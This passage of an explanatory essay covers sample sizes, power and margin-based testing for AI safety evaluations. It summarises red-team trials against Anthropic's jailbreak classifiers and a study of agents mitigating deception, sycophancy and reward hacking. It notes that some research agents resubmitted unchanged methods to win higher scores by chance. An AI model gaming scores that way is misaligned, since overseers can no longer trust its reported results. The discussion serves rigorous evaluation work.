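The test has to reject the null hypothesis that the cut is M or less. At a one-sided 5% error rate, it does so when the observed cut is at least 1.645 standard errors above M. For 80% power, the observed cut has to clear that bar in 80% of tests. Since 80% of observed cuts lie above a point 0.842 standard errors below D, D must be 0.842 standard errors above the bar. The distance from M to D is therefore 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Writing z_α and z_β for these two multipliers and solving for n gives

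n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / (D − M)²

In a test against no difference, M is zero. If an intervention halves a harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, V is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875, and (D − M)² is 0.005² = 0.000025. Dividing V by (D − M)² gives 595, and multiplying by 2.487² gives about 3,679 prompts per arm. A two-sided test uses 1.960 instead of 1.645 and needs about 4,670. Some textbooks average the two rates when they calculate the bar, as *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* does, but this adds only about three prompts per arm here.

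Rarer harms need much larger tests. Detecting a halving takes about 340 prompts per arm when the starting rate is 10%, and about 37,000 when it is 0.1%. The number of prompts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate, because the test must produce enough harmful answers to compare.

The usual 80% power is a habit that, as Lakens observes in *Sample Size Justification*, lacks a solid justification. Lakens adds that weighing the consequences would probably lead more researchers to aim for 90% or 95%. By the formula, 90% power takes 39% more prompts than 80%, and 95% takes 75% more. Running extra prompts is often a small burden compared with rejecting a good safeguard, so the higher power may well be worth it.

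### What a stated minimum adds

If the filter truly cuts harmful answers from 10% to 4%, the company needs about 220 prompts per arm to reject "no difference" and about 880 to reject "a cut of 3 points or less". The true cut is 6 points from zero but only 3 from the margin, and halving the distance quadruples the number of prompts needed. The table gives the numbers for other true cuts from the same 10% rate. All figures assume a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power.

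| True cut in points | Prompts per arm to reject "no difference" | Prompts per arm to reject "a cut of 3 points or less" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,070 | no number is enough |
| 4 | 570 | 9,050 |
| 5 | 340 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 220 | 880 |
| 7 | 150 | 460 |

A filter that cuts harm by exactly 3 points will pass the second test only 5% of the time, however many prompts the company uses. So to plan a minimum-effect test, the company must guess how far the filter's effect exceeds the margin. If it expects a cut of only 4 points, it may decide the test is not worth running.

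Medical researchers use the same formula. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* gives the example of a drug with an 85% cure rate and a rival with 65%. Showing that the first drug is more than 5 percentage points better takes 98 patients per group. With no margin, showing only that it is better takes 55 per group.

A wrong guess about the true effect can leave such a trial too small. *Efficacy of electroacupuncture on insomnia disorder in older adults* describes a trial whose researchers expected the treatment to improve a sleep score by 3.8 points more than the control, as it had in an earlier single-centre trial. They set the margin at 1.8 points, the top of the published range for the smallest improvement that matters to patients. With a one-sided 2.5% error rate and 90% power, they needed 85 people per group, which they raised to 107 to allow for dropouts. Without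 the margin, 24 per group would have been enough. But if the true difference is 3 points, the trial needs 234 per group.

Many evaluators instead test against no difference and choose enough prompts to detect the smallest effect of interest if it is real. *Superiority and non-inferiority* describes this as the convention for trials meant to show that one treatment is better. The company would then set D to 3 points and M to zero, which gives 1,070 prompts per arm. This test would rarely miss a worthwhile filter, but it would also accept many that are not worthwhile, because any observed cut above about 2 points would be significant.

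Riesthuis and Cribbie found that many of the psychology studies they reviewed ran a minimum-effect test without accounting for it in the power calculation. As the table shows, that mistake can leave a study with a quarter or less of the data it needs.

### What a fixed number of prompts can detect

Evaluators often start with a published set of prompts, so they cannot choose n freely. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that the size of a language benchmark usually comes from the dataset rather than from any calculation of power. The useful question is then how large an effect the set can detect, and rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect:

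D = M + (z_α + z_β) × √(V / n)

V depends on p₂ and therefore on D, so the evaluator starts with a guess for D, uses it to calculate a better one, and repeats until D stops changing. With 1,000 prompts per arm and a starting rate of 10%, a one-sided test against no difference has 80% power to detect a cut of about 3.1 points. If the test is against the company's 3-point margin instead, the true cut must be about 5.8 points for the test to have 80% power.

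*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often each of eight widely used safety test suites would detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests with 520 and 400 prompts, reach 22.6% and 18.7%. With AdvBench, an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers in one arm and two or three in the other, a gap that chance often produces.

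These figures reflect only the length of each suite. Kaur assumed the same 1% rate for all eight, treated every prompt as independent, and ran 8,000 simulated comparisons for each case with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer, so it measures over-refusal, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges that putting them on one scale is a simplification but argues that it is justified because developers cite all eight as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

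The assumed failure rate matters most. At a rate of 8%, detecting a halving takes only about 430 prompts per arm, and Kaur found that half of the suites had adequate power. AdvBench is therefore useful to a developer whose model still fails on 8% of hostile prompts, but it can't show whether a new safeguard halved the remaining harm in a better-defended model. Kaur's figures also apply only to tests against a null hypothesis of no difference. If a safeguard halved a 1% rate, an evaluator would need about 14,700 prompts per arm to show that the rate fell by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

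The formula becomes unreliable when harmful answers are few, because it assumes that observed cuts follow a bell curve. For HarmBench it gives a power of about 20.5%, slightly above Kaur's simulated 18.7%. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, which concerns a different kind of test, also found the textbook formula miscalibrated at the sample sizes the formula recommends. Simulation is safer when the evaluator expects only a handful of harmful answers. A short program can draw random counts for both arms a few thousand times, apply the planned test to each pair and count the rejections.

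The evaluator also needs an estimate of the starting rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running a pilot with the planned model, prompts and grading, then allowing for the pilot's own uncertainty. The pilot should supply the rate and the variability, but it is a much less reliable source for the size of the effect.

### Testing both versions on the same prompts

All the numbers so far are for evaluations in which each arm gets its own random draw of prompts. Using the same prompts in both arms usually requires fewer trials. Some prompts are much better than others at drawing out harmful answers, and with separate draws one arm may get more of them by chance. Sharing the prompts removes this difference between the arms.

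The evaluator records two outcomes for each prompt and analyses the difference between them. For harmful-or-harmless grades, V in the formula becomes the share of prompts whose grades differ between the two arms, minus D². Suppose the company's filter reads the chatbot's finished answers and blocks some of them. The company can then apply the filter to recorded answers, so it can remove harm but not add any. If the filter cuts the rate from 10% to 4%, the grades differ on exactly 6% of prompts, and V falls from 0.1284 to 0.0564. Rejecting "a cut of 3 points or less" then takes about 390 prompts in total, each used in both arms, instead of 880 per arm.

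The required sample size shrinks less when an intervention improves some answers and worsens others. Extra training might fix the answers to 8% of prompts and worsen the answers to another 2%. The net improvement is still 6 percentage points, but results differ between the arms on 10% of prompts, so the company needs about 660 prompts.

Areias and colleagues planned their study of a mental-health safety layer around McNemar's test, a paired test that uses only the cases where the two conditions disagree. Their effect size, Cohen's h, doesn't account for how often they disagree. By the paired formula, their 197 conversations would give 80% power to detect a 9-point gain only if the layer changed the verdict in at most about 21% of them. This mattered little because the observed gains were large, but a study expecting a small gain should estimate the disagreement rate in a pilot.

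### Asking each question several times

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these calculations together for language models, and later guides repeat one of its examples, in which an evaluator compares two models on 198 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. With one answer per question from each model, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 percentage points. Averaging ten answers per question from each model lowers it to 7.5 points.

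The improvement is limited because a score varies by chance with both the choice of questions and the model's answers on a given run. Repeated answers reduce only the variation from the model's answers. Ten times as many questions would reduce both kinds of variation and lower the minimum detectable effect to about 4.2 points.

Miller's example miscalculates the variance of the difference between the two models' question-by-question scores. It assumes that the scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12, but it uses 1/9. Correcting this changes the two figures to about 12.9 and 6.8 points. In a second example, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference without any randomness in the answers falls from 969 to about 730. The advice to ask each question repeatedly is still sound, but Miller's rule that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions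 has less support.

Running each prompt several times helps the company if the same attack works on some runs and fails on others, because more runs give a more precise estimate of its success rate. If each attack either always works or never does, a second run adds no information. A pilot with five or ten answers to each of a few dozen prompts would show which case is closer to the truth.

Some evaluators try to remove run-to-run variation by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, every answer becomes either certainly right or certainly wrong, which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature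 also means that the evaluator tests a different system from the one people will use.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Many safety test sets contain groups of similar prompts. An author writes a template, such as a role-play in which the chatbot pretends to have no rules, and inserts ten different harmful requests into it. If the template works on a model, it tends to work for most of the ten requests, so the ten results provide less information than results from ten unrelated prompts would.

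The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts count as about 526. Kaur adds that with 25 prompts per template the design effect is 3.4, which leaves 29% of the nominal sample.

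A company that needs 880 independent prompts per arm would therefore need about 1,670 from such templates. Adding templates helps more than adding prompts to existing templates. If the company has only 100 templates at this correlation, it needs about 66 prompts from each, or 6,600 per arm. However many prompts it draws from those 100 templates, they can't provide more information than 1,000 independent prompts would.

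Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. Miller found that allowing for grouping made the standard error of Anthropic models' scores about three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions provide roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so evaluators have to estimate the effect for each test set. When both arms use the same templates, the relevant correlation is among the per-prompt differences between the arms, which may be lower than the correlation among the raw results.

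Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group, and a report that does not distinguish prompts from responses can be impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, but each of the four cases is a prompt, and for one of them about half of the responses were bad. A reader can work out the share of prompts that ever produced a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

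### Why small studies exaggerate

Small tests tend to miss real effects and overstate the ones they find. Suppose a filter cuts harmful answers from 10% to 7%, and an evaluator tests it with 200 prompts per arm. The standard error is 2.8 points, so in a two-sided test only an observed cut of about 5.5 points or more is significant. The true cut is 3 points, so chance must nearly double it to produce a significant result, which happens about 19% of the time. Those significant results show an average cut of about 7 points.

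A vendor that runs many such tests and advertises only the significant ones will, without falsifying anything, show customers filters that appear to cut harm by 5.5 points or more, though perhaps none of them does.

Statisticians call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains that it depends only on the true effect divided by the standard error, and so falls as power rises. The ratio is about 2.9 at 13% power, about 2.3 for the 200-prompt test, and only about 1.1 at 80% power. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an example by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and had the wrong sign 24% of the time. In the 200-prompt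 test, fewer than 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign.

Comparisons of language models have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) simulated comparisons of two classifiers and found that exaggeration was greater when the test set was smaller, the true difference was smaller, or the classifiers agreed on fewer items. The last result follows from the paired formula, in which the noise comes from disagreement between the classifiers.

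When a small, noisy study finds a significant effect, the noise helped to produce that result. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) calls it a known fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because it showed up even in a small, noisy study.

Exaggerated results can also lead to a badly planned next study. If the company uses the average significant cut, 7 points, as its guess for D, the formula gives 460 prompts per arm to show a cut of more than 3 points. The true cut is 3, so the larger test will fail 95% of the time, and people may conclude that the filter has stopped working. It is safer to plan for an effect well below the pilot's estimate, such as the lower end of its interval. If that lower end is below the margin, the pilot gives little reason yet to expect success.

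### Two ways to misuse power

The smallest effect that matters depends only on the filter's benefits and drawbacks, so it is a mistake to equate it with the minimum detectable effect. Lakens (2017) argues that a study's design still shows which effects the researchers care about. A psychologist who plans for 90% power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations has chosen a sample size at which observed effects below 0.3 can never be significant, so presumably effects that small are of no interest. This inference is reasonable if the researcher chose the sample size freely and understood the consequences. It fails for an evaluator who used AdvBench because it was available. The benchmark's 520 prompts are not evidence that halving a 1% harm rate is unimportant.

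Minimum detectable effects are more useful for showing what a study may have missed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looked for biases that language models do not mention, reports minimum detectable effects alongside its findings. Its final tests used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, and the 52 biases it detected ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. It found the smallest in the tests with more data or less strict corrections for multiple testing. The study therefore had little chance of finding a bias of half a percentage point.

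The other misuse is to calculate power after the test, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. Evaluators do this to explain a disappointing result, as in "the filter was not significant, but the test had only 47% power". Result (b), an observed cut of 5 points with 200 prompts per arm, gives roughly that figure. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists this "observed power" as a common reporting error, because it is only the p-value in another form. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values give less.

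Very different results can also have similar observed power. Schmidt and Heimel (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, compare two medical results that each have an observed power of 7%. One is so imprecise that the treatment might greatly reduce or nearly double the risk, while the other shows that any effect is within about 1%. In the company's case, result (d) has an observed power between 5% and 6% and rules out a worthwhile cut. Rates of 10% and 9.5% with 200 prompts per arm would have an observed power in the same range but rule out very little.

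Schmidt and Heimel accept power calculations for a stated, meaningful effect when someone is planning another study. After result (b), the company could cite the 19% chance of detecting a true 3-point cut as a reason to run a larger test, but it should judge result (b) itself by the interval.

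## Testing whether harm fell by enough

A minimum-effect test works like the plain comparison of two rates, except that the margin takes the place of zero. The evaluator chooses the margin M, runs both arms, and divides the distance between the observed cut and the margin by the standard error:

z = (observed cut − M) / standard error

At a one-sided 5% error rate, a z above 1.645 rejects the null hypothesis "the cut is M or less".

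With the company's 3-point margin, result (c) passes easily. Its cut of 6 points has a standard error of 0.80, so z is about 3.7 and the p-value is about 0.0001. Result (e) fails because its cut of 4 points is only 1 point above the margin, with a standard error of 1.21, so z is 0.83 and the p-value is 0.20. The same data were enough to reject "no difference" with a p-value of 0.001.

A confidence interval always gives the same verdict as the test, because the two rules are the same inequality rearranged. The filter passes if the one-sided 95% lower limit on the cut, which is the observed cut minus 1.645 standard errors, is above the margin. This limit is 4.7 points in (c), which passes, and 2.0 points in (e), which fails. It is also the bottom of a two-sided 90% interval. An evaluator who requires the whole two-sided 95% interval to be above the margin is testing at a stricter error rate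 of 2.5%.

Some margins are relative, such as "harmful answers must fall by at least half". The evaluator then checks whether the rate with the filter is below half the rate without it. In result (c), half the unfiltered rate of 10% is 5%, 1 point above the observed 4%. The standard error of this gap is √((0.25 × 0.09 + 0.0384) / 2,000), or 0.55 points, so z is 1.8 and the p-value is 0.035. Result (c) also supports the claim that the filter at least halved the rate, though much less strongly than it supports a 3-point cut.

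### Three-sided testing

Failing a minimum-effect test does not show that a filter is inadequate. Results (d) and (e) both fail the test, but (d) rules out a worthwhile cut in harm, while (e) leaves the question open. In *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) explain a procedure that distinguishes these cases. Goeman, Solari and Stijnen developed it for medical statistics in 2010.

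The evaluator sets a margin on each side of zero, for example a 3-point cut and a 3-point rise in harmful answers. The procedure then tests three claims together: harm fell by more than the upper margin, harm rose by more than the lower one, or the effect lies between the two. If the data support none of these claims, the result is inconclusive. With an overall error rate of 5%, the evaluator accepts either of the first two claims if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the relevant margin, and the third if the whole 90% interval lies between the margins. (The tutorial's general formulas swap the labels of the two intervals, but its worked percentages are right.)

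The intervals differ because the mistakes an evaluator can make depend on the true effect. If the true effect lies between the margins, the evaluator could wrongly place it above or below them, so each of those claims gets half of the 5% error rate. If the true cut is above 3 points, every wrong claim requires data that seem to rule out a cut that large, so limiting the chance of such data to 5% also limits the total chance of a wrong claim to 5%.

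| Result | Cut in points | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict with margins of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 1.4 | Between the margins |
| (b) | 5 | 0.7 to 9.3 | −0.1 to 10.1 | Inconclusive |
| (c) | 6 | 4.7 to 7.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 | Above |
| (d) | 0.2 | −1.4 to 1.8 | −1.7 to 2.1 | Between the margins |
| (e) | 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.4 | Inconclusive |

None of these filters raised the harmful-answer rate, but extra training sometimes does. If it raised the rate from 10% to 16% with 2,000 prompts per arm, the interval for the rise would run from 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points and the verdict would be "below".

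The two margins don't have to be equal. A company that would tolerate a rise of at most 1 point could set the lower margin there. Result (d) would then be inconclusive, because its 90% interval extends to a rise of 1.4 points. The company would still know not to buy the filter, but it wouldn't know whether the filter does harm.

The procedure is most useful when each verdict leads to a different action, as in Isager and Fitzgerald's example. A company tests a sales tactic and will ban it if monthly sales per branch fall by more than $10,000, require it if they rise by more than that, and let branches choose if the effect is smaller. If the result is inconclusive, the company keeps collecting data until it reaches a verdict. That last step needs a correction, because testing repeatedly at the same threshold raises the chance of a false verdict.

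Some researchers instead combine a test against no difference with an equivalence test. Isager and Fitzgerald object that this combination cannot show that an effect is large enough. In result (e), for example, the cut differs significantly from zero, and an equivalence test cannot show that it is smaller than 3 points, but neither fact is good evidence that it is larger than 3 points.

### A cut that clears any plausible margin

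Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests them on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's accompanying announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

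The announcement mentions 10,000 generated prompts, while the paper reports 5,681 attempts that were kept out of the training data. Anthropic may have generated 10,000 and scored only 5,681. The difference hardly affects the result. With 5,681 attempts per arm, the cut of 81.6 points has a 95% interval from 80.6 to 82.6, and with 10,000 the interval is 80.8 to 82.4. The interval would be wider if many attempts resembled each other, but even if they carried only as much information as 57 independent attempts, it would still start at about 71 points, which is higher than any plausible margin.

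The main doubt is about the choice of attempts. Anthropic included many of the most effective known attacks, which helps explain why 86% succeeded against the unprotected model. Perhaps 10% of attempts succeed in an operator's ordinary hostile traffic, so the success rate there could not fall by 81.6 points. Anthropic also generated both the training examples and the test attempts synthetically. Sharma and colleagues included novel attacks in the test, but these may still resemble the training data more than attacks invented by outsiders would.

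Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. The first trial used an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In that trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week, with eight questions. Some 339 people got past at least one question, spending roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a strategy that Anthropic considered borderline.

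This doesn't contradict the 4.4% figure, which is an average over a fixed set of attempts. A universal jailbreak matters because other people can reuse it, and the average over older attempts is then a poor guide to their chances. The public trial was also easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Since nobody attacked an unprotected model under the same conditions, the trial cannot show how much the classifiers reduced the risk from human attackers. The synthetic test estimates the reduction precisely, but possibly for the wrong population of attacks.

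### Two vulnerabilities against thirteen

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier". The older system used one classifier for the user's input and another that saw only the chatbot's output. The exchange classifier reads the output together with the conversation that produced it, so it can recognize harmful content that looks harmless on its own.

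Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The paper reports this as 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, although its printed counts give 2.1.

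The counts are enough for an exact test, which is calculated here and does not come from the paper. The new system received 24.5% of all the queries. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in the new one. The probability that two or fewer would do so is then

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

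This is the one-sided p-value for a test of no difference. The new system's rate is 0.47 times the old one's, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.05 to 2.1. The data are therefore consistent with the new system being twenty times harder to break, no harder, or twice as easy.

A minimum-effect test gives an even less favourable result. If the margin is a halving of the rate, the null is only just true when the rate has exactly halved. Each vulnerability found then has a 14% chance of being in the new system, and the p-value is 0.65. The new system received too few queries for this test to reach significance. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If they had found even one, the test against no difference would have been non-significant (p = 0.11). If they had found none, that test would have been significant (p = 0.03), but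 the minimum-effect test still would not have been (p = 0.14).

These calculations treat the vulnerabilities as independent events, which probably makes the interval too narrow. Each of an attacker's attempts builds on earlier ones, and one good idea can produce several successful attacks. With only 15 vulnerabilities in total, a few skilled attackers could account for much of the difference between the counts, and moving one such attacker to the other system could change the result.

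The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the older test and Claude Opus 4 in the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. They may be right, but this comparison cannot be used to check it. They did make the comparison fairer by setting both systems to refuse 0.1% of the requests in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

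The vulnerability counts add little support, but the new design may well be better for other reasons. Its classifier has more information because it sees the whole exchange, and it addresses weaknesses that attackers had already exploited. In the older system, attackers found four strategies that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. In the new system they found one, after 100 hours, although one discovery is weak evidence of how long the next would take.

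Cunningham and colleagues then tested a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small classifier screens all exchanges and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. The researchers write that this rate "matches" that of the exchange classifier, and the two rates are almost identical, at about 0.009 per thousand queries. However, the exact 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.16 to 10. The two-stage version could be anywhere from about six times harder to break to ten times easier, so the data do not show that the systems are equally robust.

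Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, which adds detectors that read the protected model's internal activity. Nobody found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is evidence about how much risk remains, but it gives no estimate of how much the new design reduced that risk.

### What "mitigated" meant

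Even when the numbers are large, it can be unclear whether an improvement was large enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For up to 48 hours, the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five public tests.

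The score for each test is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 60% good answers to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%, which halves its bad answers. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model shows no improvement on one of the tests. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model pursues a measurable stand-in for what the user wants.

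Chen and colleagues chose the tests and the formula in advance, barred the agents from using test data, and required a written description of each method before its results were known, but they did not state a minimum gain. "Mitigated" meant that the trained model did significantly better than the untrained one, so the null hypothesis was no difference. If they had required a method to close a quarter of the gap, all ten best estimates would have qualified, though the one for sycophancy would have barely done so. Six would have qualified if the threshold had been half the gap, and three if it had been three-quarters.

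An average can also hide how little improvement there was on one test. For sycophancy, the best method closed about 68% of the gap on one test and 33% on another. The geometric mean across all three was 26%, so the method must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third. A reader who needs improvement on every test would want a separate margin for each.

Chen and colleagues later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), dropping the word "reliably". One of its additional experiments shows why a small positive score is not enough. It used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model converses with another and tries to provoke misbehaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception. A method that ranked near the bottom, with a barely positive score on the public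 tests, worsened this to 8.1.

The best method for reducing deception lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to about 5.7. That is only 28% of the distance to 1, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the public tests. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the distance. The paper describes both methods as mitigations, but if an operator had required a fall of at least 2 points, only the prompt-injection method would have passed.

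Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the headline percentages are also somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of roughly 150 attempts and the scores contain noise. Their monitoring also caught 26 runs in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. The evidence of some benefit is stronger than the evidence about its size, because for all ten failures the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw.

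Anthropic's summary of the study uses the phrase "without degrading capabilities", which raises the same problem in reverse. The researchers rejected a method only if its 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. This check usually misses drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The revised paper more cautiously describes capability as "largely" preserved.

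In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version that Anthropic released after its full training closed 72%. This comparison offers a more natural standard, and the new method achieved about 90% of the established method's gain. The developer would have to decide before seeing the result how large a loss it would accept and still call the new method "nearly" as good.

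### Whether an interval makes the test unnecessary

Nunnally preferred to estimate effects openly, which suggests an objection to testing whether harm fell by enough, because a verdict of "passed" or "failed" seems only to discard information. If an evaluator reports the estimated cut in harm and its 95% interval, readers can already see the likely size of the effect and how uncertain it is.

The objection is right that an evaluation should report the estimate and its interval. "The cut exceeds 3 points" could describe an estimate of 5 points or 50, and a reader with a different margin needs the numbers. Evaluators can also skip calculating the test, because Isager and Fitzgerald show that comparing the intervals with the margins gives exactly the same conclusions.

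But the comparison still needs margins. The interval for result (e) runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points. A vendor can emphasize that the filter may cut harm by 6 points, and a sceptic can reply that it may cut it by less than 2. Both describe the interval correctly, but the interval alone can't settle whether to buy the filter. Somebody has to specify how large a reduction would be enough. Otherwise, readers often check only whether the interval includes zero, which repeats the test against no difference.

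The exact margin matters little when a result is as clear as that of the first Constitutional Classifiers test or as vague as the exchange classifier's. It matters most for results in between, where evaluators are also most tempted to choose the margin after seeing the results.

A company could also skip the hypothesis test and buy any filter whose estimated cut exceeds 3 points, including the one in result (e). This rule is reasonable if buying a poor filter is about as bad as rejecting a good one and the company can easily reverse its decision. Testing at a 5% error rate makes more sense when a false success is much worse than a missed opportunity, for example because the company would remove an older safeguard to make room for the new one. The rule also works badly when the estimate belongs to the best of many candidates. Whether it tests or uses this rule, the company needs to know what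 cut would justify the filter's cost.

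## Testing whether side effects are small enough

After result (c), the company knows that its filter removes enough harmful answers, but it still has to count wrong refusals. Finding "no significant increase in refusals" would not be enough, because that result is easiest to get with little data.

For example, suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests without the filter, and the company will accept only a rise of less than 0.5 percentage points. A bad filter raises the rate to 3%, while a good one leaves it unchanged. The table compares a test of the null hypothesis of no difference with a non-inferiority test, where the evaluator must show that the rise is smaller than the 0.5-point margin.

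| Harmless requests per arm | Bad filter shows "no significant increase" | Bad filter passes the non-inferiority test | Good filter passes the non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | practically never | 81% |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough for 200 requests. The bad filter fails the non-inferiority test at almost any sample size, and the test gives a vendor with a good filter a reason to collect more data.

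### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test shows that an effect is small in both directions. Suppose the company moves its chatbot to cheaper hardware and wants the refusal rate to stay the same. A rise would annoy customers, and a fall might mean that the chatbot had become less careful. With 10,000 requests per arm, the chatbot refuses 2.0% before the move and 2.1% after it. The rise is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.20. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests or TOST, has four steps:

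1. Before collecting data, choose the margins, here 0.5 points in each direction.
2. Test the null hypothesis "refusals fell by 0.5 points or more". The observed change is (0.1 + 0.5) / 0.20 = 3.0 standard errors above this boundary, so the p-value is 0.001.
3. Test the null hypothesis "refusals rose by 0.5 points or more". The observed change is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.20 = 2.0 standard errors below this boundary, so the p-value is 0.023.
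4. Claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. The larger one, 0.023, serves as the p-value for the whole procedure.

The matching interval rule, as in three-sided testing, is that the whole 90% interval must lie between the margins. Here the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 points, so the chatbot passes.

A non-inferiority test uses only the step that checks for a harmful change. The company's filter can add refusals but cannot remove any, so only step 3 matters. Under the interval rule, the upper limit, which is the observed rise plus 1.645 standard errors, must be below the margin. Drug trials often use a one-sided error rate of 2.5% instead, which replaces 1.645 with 1.96.

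If the company had measured the same two rates with only 2,000 requests per arm, the p-value in step 3 would be 0.19 and the result would be inconclusive.

Drug researchers once used a different rule, called the power approach. They called two products equivalent if a test against no difference was non-significant and had at least 80% power to detect a difference that mattered. This is better than ignoring power, but a very precise study can fail the test because of a difference too small to matter. With 200,000 requests per arm, a rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would be significant and the chatbot would fail, although the data would show that the rise is below 0.2 percentage points. The statistician Donald Schuirmann compared the power approach with TOST in 1987, and researchers in many fields now use TOST.

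Neither an equivalence test nor a non-inferiority test protects against a poor measurement. If the grader misses half of all refusals, a true rise of 0.8 points looks like 0.4, and with a large enough sample the test will wrongly conclude that the rise is below the margin. The same can happen if the test requests are so innocent that no filter would block them. The company can check for these problems by also testing a filter that it knows is too strict. If the evaluation doesn't show a clear rise in refusals for that filter, a pass for the real one is only weak evidence that its side effects are small.

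### Nineteen refusals in 5,000 conversations

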